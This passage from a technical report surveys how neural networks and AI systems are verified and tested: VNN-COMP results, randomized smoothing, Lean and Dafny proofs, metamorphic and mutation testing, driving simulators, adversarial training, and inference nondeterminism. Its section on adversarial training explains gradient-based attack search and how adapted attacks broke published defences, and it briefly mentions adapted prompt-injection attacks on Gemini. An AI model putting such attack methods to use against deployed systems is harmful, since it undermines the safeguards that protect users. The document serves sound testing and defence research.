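α,β-CROWN proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. On ACAS Xu, three tools settled all 186 questions, and in 47 of them the network broke the stated property. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months, mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 writing the code. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that looks for a counterexample, tries straight-line bounds and never splits, so its 46% indicates how many of the questions are fairly easy.

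The 94% is a share of questions that people chose for a competition. Nearly a third of the questions concern one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights each. The largest network, the image classifier VGGNet-16, has 138 million weights, but it accounts for only 18 questions, some of which let only a single pixel vary. Difficulty also depends on the size of the input region and the type of network. Transformers, the type behind language models, are especially hard to verify. For that reason, the designers of the benchmark devoted to them made its two image classifiers shallow and replaced one standard component. Each has at most 76,000 weights. Some of the image generators in another benchmark are larger transformers, but they have only five inputs. Language models have billions of weights, so nothing in these results suggests that engineers could prove a useful property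 of an entire language model this way.

Agate's 955 wrong answers came largely from a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The smaller counts are more worrying, because users rely on a verifier to be right every time. They may also be too low, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the questions in advance. For those questions, the organizers can tell that a proof is wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, the false proof earns full points. To address this, one benchmark hides known counterexamples, and another consists of 100 encoded 3-SAT puzzles with known answers.

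Rounding can even make it unclear whether a counterexample is valid. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that some counterexamples broke the property on one machine but not on another. On a benchmark of 200 image questions, the tool NNV claimed 190 proofs while α,β-CROWN got credit for 29 counterexamples. The two must have contradicted each other on at least 19 questions, yet neither lost points. When the organizers allowed a rounding tolerance of one millionth, NNV's count of wrong answers rose from 0 to 19. The 2026 rules are stricter about which counterexamples can overturn a proof, but many verifiers still analyze the network as if it used exact numbers, when it actually runs on rounded ones.

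Developers can also make a network easier to verify through certified training, which adjusts the weights so that simple bounds are enough for a proof, but lowers the network's accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, on which ordinary networks score well above 90%. If each pixel value may change by up to 2 levels out of 255, the best of the certified networks classifies 84% of the photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that the answer is stable for 66%. For changes of up to 8 levels, the best figures are 58% and 35%. The proofs can also take a long time. On 60,000 questions across six such networks, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 5% even with 1,000 seconds for each.

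### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem of size by never looking inside the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel value, and returns the class that the network picks most often. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the network picks the leading class with probability at least pA and every other class with probability at most pB. Then the answer stays the same under any change to the image smaller than

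R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations (0.5 becomes 0, and 0.99 becomes 2.33). The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The theorem works because a slightly altered image produces almost the same distribution of noisy copies as the original, so a class that is clearly the most common among one image's copies must also be the most common among the other's.

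With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the certified radius R is 0.58. The guarantee then covers a change of more than half the brightness scale in a single value. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical colour image, the guarantee covers only about 0.4 of a brightness level per value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

The system can only estimate pA by sampling, so the statistical limits on testing apply here too. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, pA is only known to be at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which limits the radius to about 0.95 when σ = 0.25. More noise gives a larger radius but makes images harder to recognize. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues got 67% accuracy with σ = 0.25 and could certify a correct answer at radius 0.5 for 49% of images. With σ = 1, accuracy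 fell to 44%, and they could certify a correct answer at radius 3 for 12% of images. Each certificate takes thousands of runs of the network and applies only to the system with the noise, not to the network alone.

### Why stability under small changes is not safety

Most of these results concern local robustness, the property that small changes to one input do not change the answer. The answer can still be wrong. If the scale identifies a photograph of a lemon as a lime, a verifier may well prove that it does the same for every slightly altered version of that photograph.

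The proofs also cover only the neighbourhoods of particular inputs. A new photograph of a different lemon will almost certainly lie outside all of them. An operator can run the verifier again on each new photograph, just as smoothing checks each new input, but this shows only that small changes to the photograph would not change the answer, not that the answer is correct.

The changes that verifiers can handle are also often not the ones that occur in practice. MetaRoom, a competition benchmark, covers the realistic problem of robots recognizing indoor objects as the camera moves, but the movements it includes are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree. Nobody has a formula for all the images that a lemon in a fogged plastic bag could produce, so a verifier cannot check them.

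Proofs about text have a similar gap. In the competition's sentence benchmark, another model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and 30 of those numbers go into the small classifier. Researchers reworded each sentence in several ways, drew a box around the resulting points, and used verifiers to try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Such a proof covers only the classifier, not the model that produces the numbers, and another rewording could land outside the box.

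ACAS Xu is better because its properties describe encounters between aircraft rather than neighbourhoods of test cases. Proof is most useful for networks like this, which have a few meaningful inputs and a requirement that engineers can write as a formula. Even then, the proof does not cover a faulty sensor or a pilot who ignores the advice. For a chatbot, the region would be everything users might type and the property would be that the reply is acceptable, and nobody can write either as a formula.

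### Proving the output instead of the model

For some tasks, users can check a model's output without knowing anything about the model. A mathematical proof can be checked mechanically, even if finding it took extraordinary effort. People can write mathematical statements and proofs in the programming language Lean, whose core program, the kernel, checks every step. If an AI system produces 999 bad proofs and one good one, the kernel accepts only the good one. The system's unpredictability wastes computing time but does not make the accepted proof less reliable.

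The most striking case so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge released it on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. Nobody could have read it in a day, but by the next day the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, had certified that it was correct.

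The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their reasons. The statement of the hypothesis was in Mathlib before the proof existed, and experts had already vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how it was added. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in those files is exactly Mathlib's statement. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. The checkers ran on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the source files could not interfere.

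Andrew Sutherland of MIT logged many of the checks on the day of the release. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that by that evening all 175,187 modules had compiled and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker processed the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

Using several checkers was a reasonable precaution. Lean's kernel had a soundness bug, a defect that could let it accept a false proof, and its developers described the bug publicly in August 2026. The ability to check a proof with more than one program is also an advantage over network verifiers, whose verdicts users must take on trust. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal should be for verifiers to output proofs that an independent program can check, which would make a wrong verdict like NeuralSAT's matter much less.

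Checking a proof's steps does not help if the theorem is stated incorrectly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles without errors. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. An unintentionally weak statement is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

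Mismatches of this kind are fairly common. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of those, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume so. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, which dates from 1960, the code proves only one of the corollaries. Reading the statement can also be a large job. Axiom, an AI company, announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem. The definitions in its statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

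### Programs with machine-checked specifications

Software developers can use the same approach. In Dafny, a language for verified programming, a programmer writes a postcondition, a statement that must be true of the result whenever the program finishes. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the postcondition would be that the result is in the list and no number in the list is larger. Dafny's verifier then tries to prove that the code always meets the postcondition. If it succeeds, the proof covers every list, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

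AI systems have become good at the narrowest version of this task, in which they are given a program and its specification and add the hints the verifier needs. DafnyBench tests this on 782 programs. Claude 3 Opus succeeded on 68% of them when the benchmark came out, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). *AxDafny* (2026) reports that a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 92.7% by June 2026.

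Writing the code as well as the proof is harder, and the difficulty varies by language. On a collection of more than 12,000 specifications, at least one of the tested models solved 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Dafny and Verus find much of the proof automatically, whereas Lean needs the author to write more of it. The best single model in Verus and Lean was GPT-5, which is several generations old, so current models would probably do better.

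In the hardest version of the task, the AI system starts from a description in ordinary language and must write the specification too. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) cite success rates of 5.5% for GPT-5.5 and 1.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 on VeriContest, a set of programming-contest problems in Rust. Their own system got 7.8% on the same problems, but with a different budget for attempts and repairs.

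They also showed that a program can count as "verified" when little has been proved about it. They rebuilt an earlier system that has a language model write Dafny code, and ran it on HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks. Dafny accepted 1,625 of 1,640 programs (99.1%), but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For these, Dafny had proved only general properties, such as that the program finishes, not that it computes the right thing. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification. That figure probably understates the number of useful proofs, since a postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference, but only 5.3% had any postcondition. On two harder sets of tasks, the figure was about 10%.

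Vempaty and colleagues built their own system to reject any program whose postcondition does not refer to the specification. This ensures that there is something to prove, but the specification may still not capture what the user wanted. In one of their examples, the specification for "return the largest number" requires only that the result be at least 0, so Dafny accepts a program that always returns 0. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the system's verified programs failed tests that had been withheld from it. Faulty tests or translations could account for some of these failures, but weak specifications seem the most likely cause.

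In ISO/IEC terms, a checked proof counts as verification, but someone must still validate the specification. One way is to turn the postcondition into a small program and run it on answers known to be right or wrong. It should accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. A requirement of "at least 0" fails this test if 0 is one of the wrong answers, because it accepts 0. This method has the usual limits of testing, but it tests only a few lines instead of a whole system. It also helps if the specification comes from someone other than the author of the proof. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis meets this condition, but in Vempaty and colleagues' system AI agents wrote both the specification and the code.

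Developers can use proof even when they can't prove everything about the final product. Amazon's cloud division did this for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, Amazon's engineers proved security properties of a model of Cedar written in Lean. They then ran the model and the production code on the same inputs and compared the results. The guarantee for the production code therefore rests partly on testing, but engineers can automatically run a very large number of comparisons because the model provides the right answers.

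### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proof from theorems and programs to what AI systems do in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that developers of AI systems above some threshold of risk or capability should have to demonstrate safety to a standard at least as strict as the one for critical infrastructure. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a bound on the chance of harm per year.

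Critics mostly accept the logic but doubt the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that a proof is about symbols and applies to reality only as far as the model is accurate. An accurate model of the threats people worry about most, such as a new pathogen, would require detailed knowledge of human bodies and their surroundings that nobody has. The specification is a problem too. If AI-written specifications for short programming exercises let through wrong programs more than a tenth of the time, a formal definition of "harm" is unlikely to be right at the first attempt.

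Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. It may overestimate dangers, as bridge engineers overestimate loads, as long as it never underestimates them. Supporters can also start with confined settings such as a power grid or a factory. This reply seems right for systems with physics that engineers already understand. It seems much less convincing for an AI agent that deals with people, because nobody has a reliable upper limit on how people might react.

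Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its director. The components of the approach have progressed unevenly. Proof checkers are strong, and AI systems can now write proofs millions of lines long, so producing proofs is less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. Researchers have had no comparable success with world models and specifications for open-ended settings.

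The existing examples with all three components are very small. One benchmark in the 2026 competition combines a controller, the equations of motion and a safety constraint into a single network, and tools must determine whether the constraint holds for every state in a bounded range. The tasks have between two and six state variables. The leading tools settled all 12 questions, with six proofs and six counterexamples. In another benchmark, a controller should always return a drone to stable flight. The world model is a small neural network that approximates the drone's equations of motion, so even a flawless proof applies to the approximation rather than the equations themselves.

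## Experiments on finding failing inputs: coverage, transformed inputs and adversarial search

Engineers can look for inputs that make a system fail even when nobody can write the requirement as a formula. Their first obstacle is the oracle problem, which is that they often have no correct answers to check the outputs against. The camera in a supermarket scale can take thousands of photographs a week, but somebody has to label each one with the fruit it shows. Another obstacle is that the system accepts meaningless inputs. Riccio and Tonella (2022) explain in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that a conventional program can reject such inputs, but a classifier of animal photographs will label a picture of a car as an animal.

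A tester needs a way to choose inputs likely to expose failures and a way to recognize a failure without a label. The developer then usually retrains the model on the failures. It is easy to get a network to handle the corrected photographs, but harder to establish whether it also fails less often on photographs used in neither the test nor the retraining.

### Neuron coverage

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its code coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. This measure is almost useless for a neural network, because every input runs the same few lines of arithmetic. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a substitute called neuron coverage, the share of the network's neurons, or small computing units, that the tests activate. The idea is that the network may have untested behaviour that depends on neurons no test has activated.

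To calculate neuron coverage, the tester runs every test input and records each neuron's output, rescaled so that the outputs in a layer run from 0 to 1. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one input. Here are the outputs of a layer of six neurons for two photographs:

| Neuron | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Covered at threshold 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
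| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | Yes |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 | Yes |
| D | 0.0 | 0.0 | No |
| E | 0.3 | 0.4 | No |
| F | 0.2 | 0.1 | No |

The first photograph covers A and B, so coverage is 33%. The second adds C, raising coverage to 50%. With a threshold of 0.25, the same two photographs would cover 67%.

DeepXplore looked for errors without knowing the correct answers by comparing several networks that do the same job. If the networks disagree about an input, at least one must be wrong. It changed the lighting of a photograph, or covered a small patch, to make the networks disagree and to activate more neurons. On three networks that read handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images activated only 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons, which seemed to leave plenty of room for more thorough testing.

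### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Some early support for coverage criteria came from adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to make a network fail. Adding them to a test set tended to raise its coverage. But *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that failures were probably found through the deliberate search for them, not through higher coverage.

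In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured how neuron coverage correlated with the share of test images that made a network fail. They took two algorithms that alter images to cause failures and added a reward for activating more neurons. By varying the reward, they produced 2,095 test sets with different coverage, each starting from 100 images. They ran these on eight networks that classified digits or small photographs or steered a car.

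Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly positive, which the researchers defined as at least 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1, and 33 were negative. These results suggest that coverage isn't a good guide. Even similar networks gave conflicting results. With one algorithm and a threshold of 0.2, the correlation was 0.76 for a ten-layer digit network and −0.23 for a five-layer one. The reward also made failures harder to find. On average, the altered images fooled the networks 65% of the time without it and 35% of the time with the largest reward. More coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

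All the failures in this experiment came from adversarial pixel changes. Riccio and Tonella note that such changes rarely occur in the field unless the camera malfunctions. Coverage might therefore do better at finding natural failures, but this experiment didn't test that.

Some of the more elaborate measures proposed since then have problems of their own. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined a leading one that scores how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, which have a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything the smaller one did. The measure's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In this example, it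 is 62.5 if the +5 and −5 come first and 100 if they come last. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%.

The most recent large experiment, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), covers language models. It started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and used two altered copies of each. One copy had a harmless change, such as a typing error that left the answer the same, and the other had a similar change that made the model answer wrongly. If coverage detects errors, the second copy should raise it much more than the first, but the average difference was only about 0.3 percentage points. For example, a measure of how often neurons go outside their normal range rose on GPT-type models by 0.216 with the harmless changes and 0.221 with the error-causing ones. Coverage apparently rises with new text whether or not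 the model gets it wrong.

Coverage did better as a guide for searching. Each method was tested on 10,000 altered texts, and random changes produced 1,589 failures. Keeping the texts that raised plain neuron coverage and altering them further produced 1,604, hardly an improvement, but guiding the search by three coverage measures combined produced 2,045. However, the methods were given the same number of texts, not the same computing time, and a random search could have used the time saved to try more texts. The models, which include BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2, are also several generations old.

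Finding 29% more failures would be valuable if retraining on them made the model more reliable, but Ren and colleagues' comparison did not test this. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) examined whether testing and retraining a network for coverage makes it more robust. It found a limited correlation between the two, which suggests that a high coverage score is a poor reason to trust a network.

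### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing, which the ISO/IEC report lists as a remedy for the oracle problem, checks whether a system's answers to two related inputs follow a rule about how they should compare, so testers don't need to know the correct answers. A pair of answers that breaks the rule is called a violation.

If a tester rotates an unlabelled photograph by ten degrees and the supermarket scale classifies the original as a lemon but the rotated copy as a lime, the first result, the second or both may be wrong. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) makes this point about programs that locate people's joints in images. The test misses the error if the scale classifies a lemon as a lime both times. With labelled photographs, the tester can catch such errors by counting how many the classifier still gets right after the change, which is how *TestifAI* (2026)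 defines its robustness score.

Testers can also combine changes and search for the combinations that cause the most violations. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) found more violations this way than by combining changes at random, and with fewer changes per image. For one model, resizing the image and evening out its brightness were particularly effective together. The best combination differed between models, so changes that are difficult for one model may not be difficult for another.

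For a language model, the change to the input can be a paraphrase. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) gave GPT-4 a statement about a man playing and asked whether it followed that he was performing. The model correctly answered "neutral", since he could have been playing at home. After a paraphrase, it answered that the conclusion did follow. Because a paraphrase should not change the answer, the error could be detected without anyone supplying the right answer.

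Cho and colleagues collected 191 such rules from earlier research and tried 36 of them on three models: a 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. In 561,267 tests, the models broke the rules 18% of the time. The rate for individual rules ranged from almost zero to 80%. The rule with the highest rate swaps two names in a one-way relation, such as parent and child, and requires the model to reverse the relation.

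### How many of the flags are false?

Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 violations by hand and judged about 62% to be real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes their software, reports that the share of false flags ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the rule and the task. They checked equal numbers for each combination of model, task and rule, so the 62% isn't an estimate for all the violations. But if it is roughly right for all of them, about one test in nine exposed a real fault.

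Most false flags occurred because the change to the input altered its meaning too much or too little. Hermes 2 did the more complicated rewriting, including the paraphrases, so the test depended partly on one of the models being tested. Other false flags came from the program that compared the answers. If a model is asked how David Bowie is related to "Space Oddity", both "singer" and "author" are right, but the program may treat them as contradictory.

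Because the texts came from labelled datasets, Cho and colleagues could also check what the rules missed. According to the labels, the models' answers to the original texts were wrong in about 37% of the tests. In nearly three-quarters of those cases, the models broke no rule, often because they made the same mistake on both versions. In another 11% of all tests, the original answer was right but the model broke a rule, so checking only the original answer against its label would have missed the fault. Metamorphic testing is therefore a poor replacement for a labelled test set, though it is useful alongside one.

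Tests on images can also report false failures. Riccio and Tonella used 220 human assessors to study five test-image generators, including DeepXplore. Automatic checkers classified 84% of the images as valid, meaning recognizable as something the classifier was meant to handle. But the generators' changes did not always preserve the original label. If a generator distorts a handwritten 4 until people read it as a 9, a classifier that outputs "9" is correct, but the generator still records a failure.

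Even a real violation can be difficult to fix, because no single line of code is at fault. A developer can change the prompt or filter the output, but *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an essay from Cho's research group, notes that the cause may lie in the model itself. The developer can also retrain the model on the altered inputs, and *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing* (2025) describes a system that generates images for this. To find out whether the repair generalizes, the developer has to leave some kinds of change out of the retraining and test on those. If the scale was retrained on rotated lemons, for example, dimly lit lemons would be a better test than more rotated ones. Cho and colleagues' experiments measure how well the rules find faults, not whether repairs generalize.

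### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks tests by planting faults. In conventional software, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as "less than" in place of "at most", and runs the tests on each copy. The mutation score is the share of copies that fail at least one test. Unlike coverage, it directly measures whether the tests can detect faults, though only planted ones.

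With a learned system, the tool can also plant faults in the training. It can, for instance, label a tenth of the lemons as limes, delete some of the photographs or remove a layer of the network, then retrain the network. Training usually involves chance, so two networks trained in the same way may disagree on a few photographs. The tester therefore trains several copies with the fault and several without it, and counts the fault as detected only if their scores differ by more than chance would explain. If the scale's 2,000 test photographs include only five lemons, the tests will probably miss the mislabelling, and the tester learns that the set needs more lemons. This method is affordable for a fruit classifier but not for a large language model, because several copies must be trained for every planted fault.

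Mutation testing improves the test set rather than the model, so it reduces failures in use only if the better tests find natural faults and developers repair them. A high mutation score is weak evidence that either will happen, because planted faults may not resemble natural ones.

### Searching for crashes in a driving simulator

Developers of self-driving cars do much of their searching in simulators, because staging near-collisions on real roads is slow and dangerous. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The car's speed, the density of the fog and the moment when the pedestrian appears can all vary. The simulator runs the scenario and records how close the car comes to the pedestrian. A search program then adjusts the settings, keeps the versions in which the car comes closest, and repeats the process until the car hits the pedestrian.

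A collision is easy to recognize without a label, but it isn't always the software's fault. If a pedestrian appears one metre in front of a fast car, no driver could stop in time, so the tester has to exclude such cases.

A simulator also allows controlled comparisons that would be nearly impossible on a road. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each unfamiliar situation with an ordinary one at the same location and with identical traffic. If the software handles the ordinary version but crashes in the unfamiliar one, the unfamiliar element is the likely cause. The paper does not argue that its results transfer directly to real roads.

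Some failures found in simulation do not recur in reality. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared real-world driving with three kinds of test: those run entirely in software, those that connect a real vehicle to a simulator, and those that mix real and virtual surroundings. It identified conditions under which failures in one setting did not carry over to another. The differences came from how the car responded to commands, what its sensors detected and how it behaved as a result. The software-only and connected-vehicle tests simplified the car's movement and sensing, while mixing real and virtual surroundings made what the car perceived more realistic.

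The proportion of simulated failures that recur in real driving depends on the simulator, the car and the scenario, so a figure from one project is of little use to another. Developers can use real measurements to make a simulator more accurate, but they still have to check its results against real driving. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of this research, warns that a simulator may also give different results when it runs the same scenario twice. Testers should therefore repeat a simulated crash several times before they attribute a mismatch with real driving to the simulator's lack of realism.

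They should also rerun some of the simulated successes on a test track. Rerunning only the crashes reveals false alarms but not the dangers the simulator missed. The zero-failure bound applies here too, so a few safe runs on the track would be weak evidence of safety.

Rerunning the same scenario in the same simulator after a repair is a weak test, because the new software may only have adapted to that simulator's pedestrians. Testing new scenarios on the real car gives much better evidence but is far more expensive. The track comparison shows whether a failure is real, but not whether repairing it prevents other failures.

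### Adversarial training

An adversarial search looks for the most harmful change to an input within a fixed limit, called the perturbation budget. It can find failures that random changes would almost never cause. Consider a simple classifier whose lead for "lemon" over "lime" is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph, with weights that are all 0.01 or −0.01. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the budget allows each to change by 8/255, or about 0.03. If every change goes in the harmful direction, the lead falls by

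3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If each change goes up or down at random, most cancel out, and the lead typically moves by only about 0.02. Deliberate changes of the same size have more than fifty times the effect.

In a real network, the best direction changes from point to point, so the search proceeds in small steps. At each step, it calculates the gradient, which shows how a slight change in each pixel would affect the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is. It then moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss and returns any pixel that has exceeded the budget to the limit.

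Adversarial training includes this search in the training itself. The standard formula is

minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ, with |δ| ≤ ε, of L(h(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a photograph, y its correct label, h the network, θ its weights and L the loss. The change δ can alter each pixel value by at most ε. The inner maximum is the worst loss that any permitted change can cause. The outer minimum is the lowest average of that worst loss that adjusting the weights can achieve. In practice, the computer finds a changed version of each photograph that causes a high loss, trains the network to classify it correctly, and then searches again because the updated network has different weaknesses.

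RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks how well such defences work. It reports ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after a search for harmful changes. These are some of its results as of April 2026 for CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, standard test | Robust accuracy, lowest known |
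|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.78% | 0% | 0% |
| Early adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| First place, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| Second place, 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Defence from 2021 | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Defence from 2020 | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |

The improvement from 44% to 74% is substantial, but the leading network was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, and the search still makes it misclassify about a quarter of the photographs. With 100 classes instead of ten, the best network on RobustBench has an ordinary accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

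The table understates how much ordinary accuracy is lost in making a network robust. The leader's ordinary accuracy is only about one point below the undefended network's, but that undefended network is smaller and far from the best available. *VanillaBench* (2026) uses an ordinary reference network that gets 99.44% on CIFAR-10, compared with 82% to 94% for the robust ones it tested at this budget. It also compared networks of the same design and found that adversarial training still reduced ordinary accuracy substantially. The supermarket scale has an accuracy of 96% and its contract requires 95%, so it could lose at most one point.

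### Why many published defences fell

A robust accuracy of 74% means that the searches tried so far found no failing input for 74% of the images. A better search can only lower the figure, whereas a proof of robustness holds against every search. The last two columns of the table differ because some researchers designed searches for particular defences. The network in second place did best on the standard test but lost the lead when researchers adapted the test to it.

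Many defences worked by disrupting the search for failing inputs. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel to one of four brightness levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and can't guide the search. The network then scores as highly robust. But changes within the test's size limit can push some pixels across a rounding boundary, so images that cause failures may still exist. An adapted test can find them by using a smooth approximation of the rounding to calculate the gradient.

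*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarizes the history of attacks on defences for image classifiers. In an early study, searches adapted to the defences evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial images. Of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, seven relied on obscuring the gradient, and adapted tests undermined them. A later study broke all thirteen defences it examined. The standard test on RobustBench combines four kinds of search, partly to catch such problems. *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts that when the test's designers applied it to more than 50 published models, they found that the original papers had often overstated robust accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Four published defences on the leaderboard have a robust accuracy below 2%.

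The inventors of these defences had usually tested them against searches designed for other networks. An attacker who knows about a defence will adapt to it, so a fair test must also be adapted to it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise found that language models' resilience to fixed tests does not necessarily carry over to adapted ones.

Adversarial training has held up better under this scrutiny than most defences, and it is the clearest evidence that repairs can generalize. The leaderboard uses photographs that were not in the training set and searches for new harmful changes to each, so the rise from 0% to 74% is a real reduction in failures on new inputs. But these changes are of the same kind as those used in training and stay within the same size limit. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that the protection does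 not transfer to other kinds of attack. A developer who trains the scale against tiny pixel changes therefore has no reason to expect it to do better with lemons in fogged plastic bags.

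## Experiments on repeatability: the same request, different results

Metamorphic and adversarial tests change the input and check whether the answer changes. A tester can also send the same input twice. With a language model, the two answers often differ even when random sampling is switched off, though many users assume they won't. If the model controls an agent, a customer could get a refund on one run and not on the next.

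### How a model without random sampling gives different answers

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a language model's choice of each token (a word or word fragment). At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same text. At higher temperatures, a pseudo-random number generator supplies the randomness. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that developers can therefore reproduce a run by restarting the generator from the same state, if everything else stays the same.

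The order of addition must also stay the same, because of rounding. An extreme example in standard double precision is

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

where 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. The computer keeps only about 16 significant digits, so adding 0.1 to such a large number leaves it unchanged.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that changes of order in language models come from variation in the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. People often blame the many processors in a graphics chip, which may finish their work in a different sequence each time, but the paper showed that this explanation is wrong for language models. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics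 chip gives identical results.

The routines that do arithmetic on a graphics chip, which engineers call kernels (no relation to Lean's kernel), divide up a sum differently depending on the size of the batch. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the request is alone in its batch, two processors share the sum so that neither is idle. One adds a and b, the other adds c and d, and the chip combines the results. If the batch contains four requests, there is enough work for each processor to take whole requests and add their numbers from left to right. With a = 0.1, b = 1e20, c = −1e20 and d = 0.1, the results are

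alone: (a + b) + (c + d) = 0

in a batch of four: ((a + b) + c) + d = 0.1

The exact answer is 0.2. Discrepancies in a real model are usually far smaller, but they arise in the same way. The server is deterministic in that the same batch always gives the same results, but a user who can't see the other requests in the batch will get answers that vary for no visible reason.

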